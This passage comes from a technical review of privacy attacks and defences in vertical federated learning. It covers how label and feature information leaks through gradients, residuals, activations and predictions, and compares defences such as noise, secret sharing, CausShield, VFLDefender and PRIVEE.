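where s lists each customer's residuals added up over all passes. (This ignores regularisation.) In logistic regression, a customer's residual almost always keeps the same sign, so the signs of s reveal the labels. The shop can solve for s only if it has at least as many independent columns as there are customers in the whole training set. This is impossible with Ant's million transactions, but quite possible for a hospital with 300 patients and thousands of laboratory values. The firms can avoid the problem by never opening the weights, as in BlindFL, but then they have to compute every later prediction together.

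Someone, usually the bank, has to receive the predictions. If the bank also knows its own weights, it can convert a predicted probability back into a score and subtract its own part to get the shop's partial score.

Sharing blocks the packing attack on masked gradients, because the key holder no longer sends back what it decrypts. But a malicious bank could attack BlindFL through the weights, because it holds a share of the shop's weights and can change that share. If it adds 1,000 to the weight for last week's purchases, the scores of two customers with 2 and 3 purchases rise by about 2,000 and 3,000, and the bank can work out the purchase counts. It can then restore the share and continue training. In CAESAR, the bank wouldn't see the jump during training because it never sees the scores. The proofs for both protocols assume semi-honest parties.

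In BlindFL the bank sees Z so that it can run the upper layers unencrypted. Fu and colleagues also describe a version in which the parties compute those layers on shares, but functions like ReLU then need slow protocols for comparing shared numbers.

### Hidden gradients and visible activations

To avoid this overhead, many systems protect only part of the training calculation. In *Towards Scalable and Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Network via Algorithmic-Cryptographic Co-design* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), the firms compute the first hidden layer together, using secret sharing or encryption. They then send the unencrypted result to a server that runs the middle layers. The server can't tell which firm contributed what, but it gets a separate row of activations for every customer, so hiding the gradient doesn't help against an attacker who needs only those rows.

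One such attack is Unsplit, which needs no example records. The label party knows the design of the feature party's network but not its weights. It starts with a random image and a copy of the network with random weights, and adjusts both in turn until the copy produces the activations that the feature party sent. Many combinations of weights and inputs give the same activations, but the known design and the regularity of images probably rule out most of them. In *CausShield*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the attack on handwritten digits, and it reproduced the digits' outlines.

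Their defence, also called CausShield, removes details from the activations that aren't needed to tell the classes apart. The feature party makes a recoloured version of each image and, without using labels, trains its network to produce the same activations for both, so that information about colour is lost. The table compares this defence with one that adds noise fitted to each image, both tested against the attack by Yao and colleagues that trains the victim's network through crafted error signals. The error is the mean squared difference between the real and the reconstructed pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, so higher is safer.

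| Defence | CIFAR-10: error | CIFAR-10: accuracy | ImageNet: error | ImageNet: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 0.029 | 70.8% | 0.014 | 59.2% |
| Strong noise | 0.053 | 58.3% | 0.030 | 49.0% |
| CausShield | 0.069 | 69.2% | 0.070 | 58.5% |

Without a defence, accuracy was 71.8% on CIFAR-10 and 63.3% on ImageNet. An error of 0.069 means a typical pixel is off by about a quarter of the full range. Jiang, Gao and colleagues count a defence as successful if the error is above 0.025. By that standard, weak noise was enough on CIFAR-10 and reduced accuracy less, although they describe it as inadequate. CausShield has a clearer advantage on ImageNet, but it also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 62.2% to 56.9%.

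The point where the parties split the network matters at least as much. With no defence, Unsplit's reconstructions got worse with each layer that the feature party kept, and at twelve layers they showed no details of the images. But Liu, Xu and colleagues found that giving the feature party more layers also makes the labels easier to infer.

These tests all used images, which firms rarely split between them, as Fu and colleagues note. Tabular data is harder to reconstruct with attacks of this kind, except for yes/no columns. Jiang, Gao and colleagues chose not to use encryption because it slows training.

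### What current software does

Two widely used open-source frameworks each have two modules for logistic regression, and the user picks one, so the answer isn't fixed by default in either framework. In FATE, the choice determines who sees the gradient. One module uses the coordinator design described earlier, and the other has no coordinator and uses a modified version of CAESAR.

SecretFlow, a framework from Ant, keeps the gradient hidden in both of its modules. One works entirely on shares, and the other is based on CAESAR and computes the gradient under encryption. SecretFlow's *linear model* page recommends the first for local or 10-gigabit networks and the second for slow connections. According to the Chinese version of the page, the encrypted module supports only two parties, and the share-based module keeps the features, labels and weights in shares throughout training. The user can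 then open the final weights or save them as shares.

Boosted trees have less protection in FATE. FATE's *hetero secureboost* page lists two additive schemes for encrypting the customers' gradients, Paillier and the faster Okamoto–Uchiyama. With either scheme, the label party decrypts the sums for the feature party's bins, as in the original SecureBoost. The page also lists a "complete secure tree" option. In the original design, this meant building the first tree from the label party's features alone, which makes it harder for the feature party to infer labels but does not hide the bin sums from the label party.

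## Does adding noise to the error signals protect them, and at what cost in accuracy?

Secret sharing hides the gradient but slows training. A faster option is to let each party read its own gradient but add noise to the error signals used to compute it. The bank adds a random number to each residual before encrypting it, and nobody removes these numbers later. In the masking protocol of Yang and colleagues, by contrast, the shop subtracts its mask and recovers the exact gradient.

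In the loan example, the residuals are 0.731 and −0.622 and the purchase counts are 2 and 3. Suppose the bank adds noise of −1.1 to the first residual and 0.4 to the second, which makes them −0.369 and −0.222. The gradient for the shop's weight becomes −1.404 instead of −0.404, and the gradient for its bias is −0.591. The shop solves the two equations, recovers the noisy residuals, and concludes that both customers defaulted, although the first repaid. The noise also distorts training. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.14 instead of 0.04.

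If the bank adds noise to the residuals before sending them, the shop can recover only the noisy residuals, however many columns it has. This holds even if a malicious shop packs extra equations into each ciphertext. Adding noise to the finished gradient instead would protect the residuals less. With 100 columns and a batch of ten, the shop would have ten equations per unknown residual, and a least-squares fit would average out much of the noise.

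### Noise on both parties' shares

Hu and colleagues add noise to protect the error signals in their two-party version of logistic regression. They work with four times the residual, z − 2y, where z is the score and y is +1 or −1. The bank's share is its own partial score minus 2y, and the shop's share is its partial score. In every round, each party adds fresh Gaussian noise to its share, encrypts the result and sends it. Each party then computes its gradient from its own exact share and the other party's noisy one, so each gradient contains only the other party's noise.

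The error in the gradient is the features multiplied by the noise, divided by 4b for a batch of b customers. If every customer's record has length at most 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the sum of b independent noise terms grows only with the square root of b. After the division, the error is typically no more than

σ / (4√b).

With σ = 10, that is 0.16 for a batch of 256 and 0.08 for a batch of 1,024. For comparison, the true gradient has length at most 0.5 in the first training step if the weights start at zero. Hu and colleagues prove a slightly looser bound that holds for all training steps at once with high probability.

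A larger batch therefore makes each gradient more accurate, but it doesn't reduce the extra loss from noise for a given number of passes over the data. In their convergence theorem, that loss is proportional to σ/√(bT), where b is the batch size and T is the number of steps. The product bT is the number of customers times the number of passes, so it doesn't depend on the batch size. Quadrupling the batch halves the error in each gradient but leaves a quarter as many steps per pass, and the two effects cancel.

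They tested the defence on two problems, with the features split evenly between the parties and batches of 256. The first was telling handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, with 12,665 training images and 30 passes. The second was predicting defaults from the credit data, with 27,000 customers and 10 passes. They controlled the noise with a privacy parameter ε, where a smaller ε means more noise, and tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5.

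Without a defence, the sign criterion identified every MNIST label for several passes. With noise, it was right about half the time at all three settings, no better than guessing. Test accuracy stayed above 90% even at ε = 0.2, but ordinary logistic regression gets more than 99% of these digits right, so an accuracy of 90% would mean at least ten times as many mistakes. Hu and colleagues describe the credit results as similar and give them only as a graph. About 78% of the customers in that dataset repaid, so accuracy would be a poor measure of how much the noise harms the model there.

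### Why they don't claim differential privacy

The parameter ε comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about random algorithms. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set of possible outputs S,

Pr[output in S on the first dataset] ≤ e^ε · Pr[output in S on the second] + δ.

At ε = 0.5, changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.65, plus δ. Someone who sees the output therefore can't be confident about any single record.

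Hu and colleagues use the standard formula for Gaussian noise but do not claim that it provides a privacy guarantee. They interpret differential privacy as protection against membership inference, or finding out whether a person is in the dataset. The parties already know this because they have matched their rows. Hu and colleagues add the noise only to blur the numbers that an attacker would solve for.

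This seems too modest in one respect, because their calculation replaces one customer's whole record, including the label, and so also covers two datasets that differ only in whether one customer defaulted. If the guarantee held, it would limit what the shop could learn about that label. For a label equally likely to be either value, the shop's best guess would be right with probability at most (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε), which is 66% for ε = 0.5 and the δ of 0.1 that they chose.

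A δ of 0.1 is very large. Researchers usually want it well below one divided by the number of records. The calculation, which Hu and colleagues call heuristic, also assumes that the weight vector never grows longer than 2. They checked that this held in their MNIST runs, but the protocol doesn't enforce it.

### Can the shop average the noise away?

The bank adds new noise in every pass, but a customer's label stays the same. Yu and colleagues point out that a participant in vertical training can match every intermediate value to a particular record in each round, because the rows are aligned. A shop that can solve its equations could therefore average a customer's noisy values across passes to reduce the noise. Hu and colleagues tested only an attacker who judges each noisy value separately.

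Suppose σ = 10 and the scores are close to zero, so the bank's share is about −2 for a defaulter and +2 for a customer who repaid. One noisy value has the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 25 values reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 2, and the sign is then right 84% of the time. After 100 passes, the shop would identify 98% of the labels by averaging. In practice it would do somewhat worse, because the shares change as the model learns.

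Hu and colleagues' formula for σ prevents this by making the noise grow with the square root of the number of passes. For 30 passes on MNIST with ε = 0.5, it gives the bank's noise a standard deviation of about 197, though they report only that it was above 10. Averaging over the 30 passes reduces the standard deviation to 36, and the sign of the average is right about 52% of the time. If the firms plan 300 passes, the formula gives at least 620, and averaging over all of them still leaves at least 36. A longer training run therefore doesn't help the attacker, provided the firms fix its length in advance.

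Noise this strong would be several times larger than the true gradient in each step. Training can still succeed because the random errors partly cancel over roughly 1,480 steps, while the true gradients continue to point in similar directions.

The protection weakens if the firms train again on the same customers. With twelve monthly retrainings, each with its own noise, the averaged noise would have a standard deviation of about 10, and the shop would guess correctly 58% of the time. To keep the original level of protection, the firms would have to account for all the runs together and add more noise to each.

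### Which attacks did noise stop?

Kang, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning*, compared several defences against the same set of attacks. Most of the team worked at WeBank. The defences change the error signals that the label party returns to the feature party:

- Laplace noise of a fixed size.
- Gaussian noise scaled to the longest error signal in the batch.
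- "Max-norm" noise, which multiplies each error signal by a random factor so that short signals look as long as the longest one.
- Marvell, a method by Oscar Li and colleagues for two classes. It chooses different noise for each class so that the two sets of noisy signals look as alike as possible for a given total amount of noise.
- Sending only the largest entries, or rounding them to a few levels.

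The table shows the results for Gaussian noise in logistic regression, given as the attacker's AUC in points above what it could achieve without the attack. A value of 50 means the attacker recovers every label, and 0 means the attack is useless. The noise lowered the model's own score by 0.8 to 1.0 points.

| Attack by the feature party | Credit, no defence | Credit, noise | Vehicle, no defence | Vehicle, noise |
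|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the signs of unencrypted error signals | 50.0 | 2.6 | 50.0 | 3.1 |
| Solves the decrypted weight gradient | 16.0 | 1.4 | 26.4 | 5.0 |
| Inverts the weight gradient by guessing labels | 18.1 | 1.0 | 36.1 | 8.3 |
| Predicts labels with its trained weights | 21.8 | 19.6 | 41.7 | 1.0 |

Solving for the error signals from the weight gradient worked only moderately well even without a defence, presumably because the batches had more rows than the feature party had columns. Kang and colleagues used a least-squares fit, which gives an estimate even when there are too few equations. Noise also defeated the attacker in the first row, who reads the error signals directly. This is the harder test, because that attacker is in the same position as one who has solved the equations perfectly.

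Laplace noise did almost as well as Gaussian noise against the first three attacks. Max-norm noise barely reduced the model's accuracy but left 25.9 points of leakage to gradient inversion on the vehicle data. This weakness is partly due to its formula, which adds no noise to the longest error signal in each batch. When one label is rare, that signal probably belongs to a customer with the rare label.

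On the credit data, Gaussian noise reduced leakage from the last attack only from 21.8 to 19.6 points. On the vehicle data, it reduced leakage to 1.0, but Laplace noise left 39.2 with about the same loss of accuracy. Kang and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the one success may not be reliable. Noise is inherently difficult to use as a defense here because an accurate joint model needs useful weights on the shop's side.

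In neural networks, Marvell gave the best overall protection against attacks on the length and direction of the error signals, usually lowering accuracy by about a point or less. No defence was reliable against model completion attacks that used 40 to 80 labelled examples. On CIFAR-10, when both parties had features, Laplace noise cut the leakage from model completion from 31.0 to 1.2 points and lowered the model's accuracy by 4.6 points. When the label party had no features, the best defence cut leakage only from 42.8 to 14.3 points, and accuracy fell by 25.1 points, from 65.7%.

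Noise also does little against Jiang and colleagues' label enumeration attack, because the random errors on individual customers largely average out over whole groups.

Kang and colleagues conclude that every defence without cryptography costs some accuracy in logistic regression, and recommend cryptographic protection when speed isn't critical.

### Setting residuals to zero

Tan and colleagues' decoy rows avoid this loss of accuracy because they leave the gradient exact. Kang and colleagues list this among existing defences, describing it as setting randomly chosen residuals to zero, but don't test it.

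Zeroing some residuals, unlike adding noise, leaves the rest exact. Suppose the bank zeroed half the residuals at random in each pass while the shop still had enough columns to solve the equations. Every nonzero residual the shop found would reveal a label, and after five passes 97% of the customers would have had at least one nonzero residual. Gaussian noise protects the labels even if the shop can solve the equations.

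### VFLDefender and its 17%

In *Vulnerabilities of Data Protection in Vertical Federated Learning Training and Countermeasures*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues study an attacker with about 1,000 complete example records. The attacker trains a practice copy of the whole joint model on them and records how its own part changes in each step. It then trains another network to infer the other party's labels or features from these changes, and applies that network during the real training. The attack recovered about 88% of labels on average over six datasets, with or without encryption. The encrypted version ran in FATE and followed Zhang and Zhu's protocol, which lets each party see its own activations and weight changes.

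In the VFLDefender defence, the label party limits and rescales the derivatives of the loss with respect to the top model's output, then replaces each with a random number of the same sign. For example, (0.3, −0.9, 0.6) might become (0.8, −0.1, 0.2). All the layers then train on the altered numbers.

The abstract describes the defence as around 17% more effective than standard encryption. The figure seems to come from one dataset, Sensorless Drive Diagnosis, which has 58,509 records of motor signals in 11 classes. Label recovery there fell by 16.7 percentage points, from 86.2% without encryption to 69.5% with the defence. With standard encryption, it was 87.3%. The table compares the defences on that dataset. Feature error is the mean squared error of the reconstruction, so higher is safer.

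| Defence | Accuracy lost by the model (points) | Labels recovered | Feature error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.2% | 0.01 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.001 | 1 | 85% | 0.019 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.01 | 30 | 57% | 0.26 |
| Differentially private training, ε = 10 | 34.1 | 55.3% | 0.21 |
| Marvell | 2.3 | 78.4% | 0.09 |
| VFLDefender | 1.0 | 69.5% | 0.14 |

An attacker who ignored the training messages and learned only from the example records would recover 62.2% of the labels, with a feature error of 0.22. VFLDefender therefore removed about 70% of what the attack gained from the messages on this dataset. It did better on the other two. On the advertising dataset Criteo, label recovery fell from 91.2% to 58.3%, compared with 55.4% from the example records alone. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 87.2% to 64.5%, compared with 62.5%. Model accuracy fell by 1.3 points on Criteo and 0.5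 points on CIFAR-10. The comparison with Marvell may be unfair, because Marvell is designed for two classes and two of the three datasets have ten or more. Zhu and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it.

Zhu and colleagues say that VFLDefender keeps the direction of the gradient, but it keeps only the signs of the entries. In logistic regression, and in networks where the label party only adds up class scores, the signs alone reveal the labels. VFLDefender would therefore leave the labels of such models exposed to a feature party that can solve for the error signals or receives them unencrypted. Zhu and colleagues' main tests used networks with a trainable top model, which mixes the signs before they reach the feature party.

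Zhu and colleagues also found that plain noise lowered accuracy by 30 points, compared with about one point in Kang and colleagues' experiments. Kang and colleagues added noise only to the signals sent to the feature party, so the label party's own layers trained on accurate errors. Zhu and colleagues added noise at the top model's output, which affects every layer, and their task had 11 classes instead of two. The amounts of noise aren't directly comparable either.

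### Noise on predictions

Some defences add noise to the finished model's predictions instead of during training. *PRIVEE* (Madabushi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) considers a label party that knows the whole joint model and uses the predicted class probabilities to reconstruct the features other firms hold about a customer. To defend against this, a trusted coordinator computes the probabilities and releases a distorted version.

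The distortion keeps the classes in order, so the most likely class stays the same and accuracy doesn't change. In the simplest version, the coordinator multiplies each probability by a random factor, drawing larger factors for higher-ranked classes. With three classes and probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it might release 3.39, 0.68 and 0.15. Ordinary differentially private noise on the same probabilities cut accuracy on MNIST by 64 points at ε = 0.5.

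On MNIST, with the attacker reconstructing a quarter of the features, the defence raised the mean squared error of the reconstruction from 0.06 to 19. An error of 19 overstates the protection, because if the pixels run from 0 to 1, an attacker who guessed 0.5 for all of them would have an error of at most 0.25. The distorted probabilities misled this attack, and an attacker who noticed could do better by ignoring them.

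Repeated predictions weaken the defence, much as repeated passes weaken the protection from noise on residuals. Over many predictions for the same customer, the smallest value the attacker sees approaches the original probability times the lower end of the random factor's range. The attacker knows that range, so it can estimate the original probability. Madabushi and colleagues prove how fast this happens, recommend limiting the number of queries, and note that their method offers no formal differential privacy.

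PRIVEE doesn't change the weight gradient, so a party that decrypts the gradient during training can still solve it. Hu and colleagues add noise only during training, so it doesn't hide later predictions. PRIVEE also requires an honest coordinator that computes the predictions itself. In the common two-party arrangement, the bank adds up the scores, so it would see the exact probabilities before anyone could distort them.
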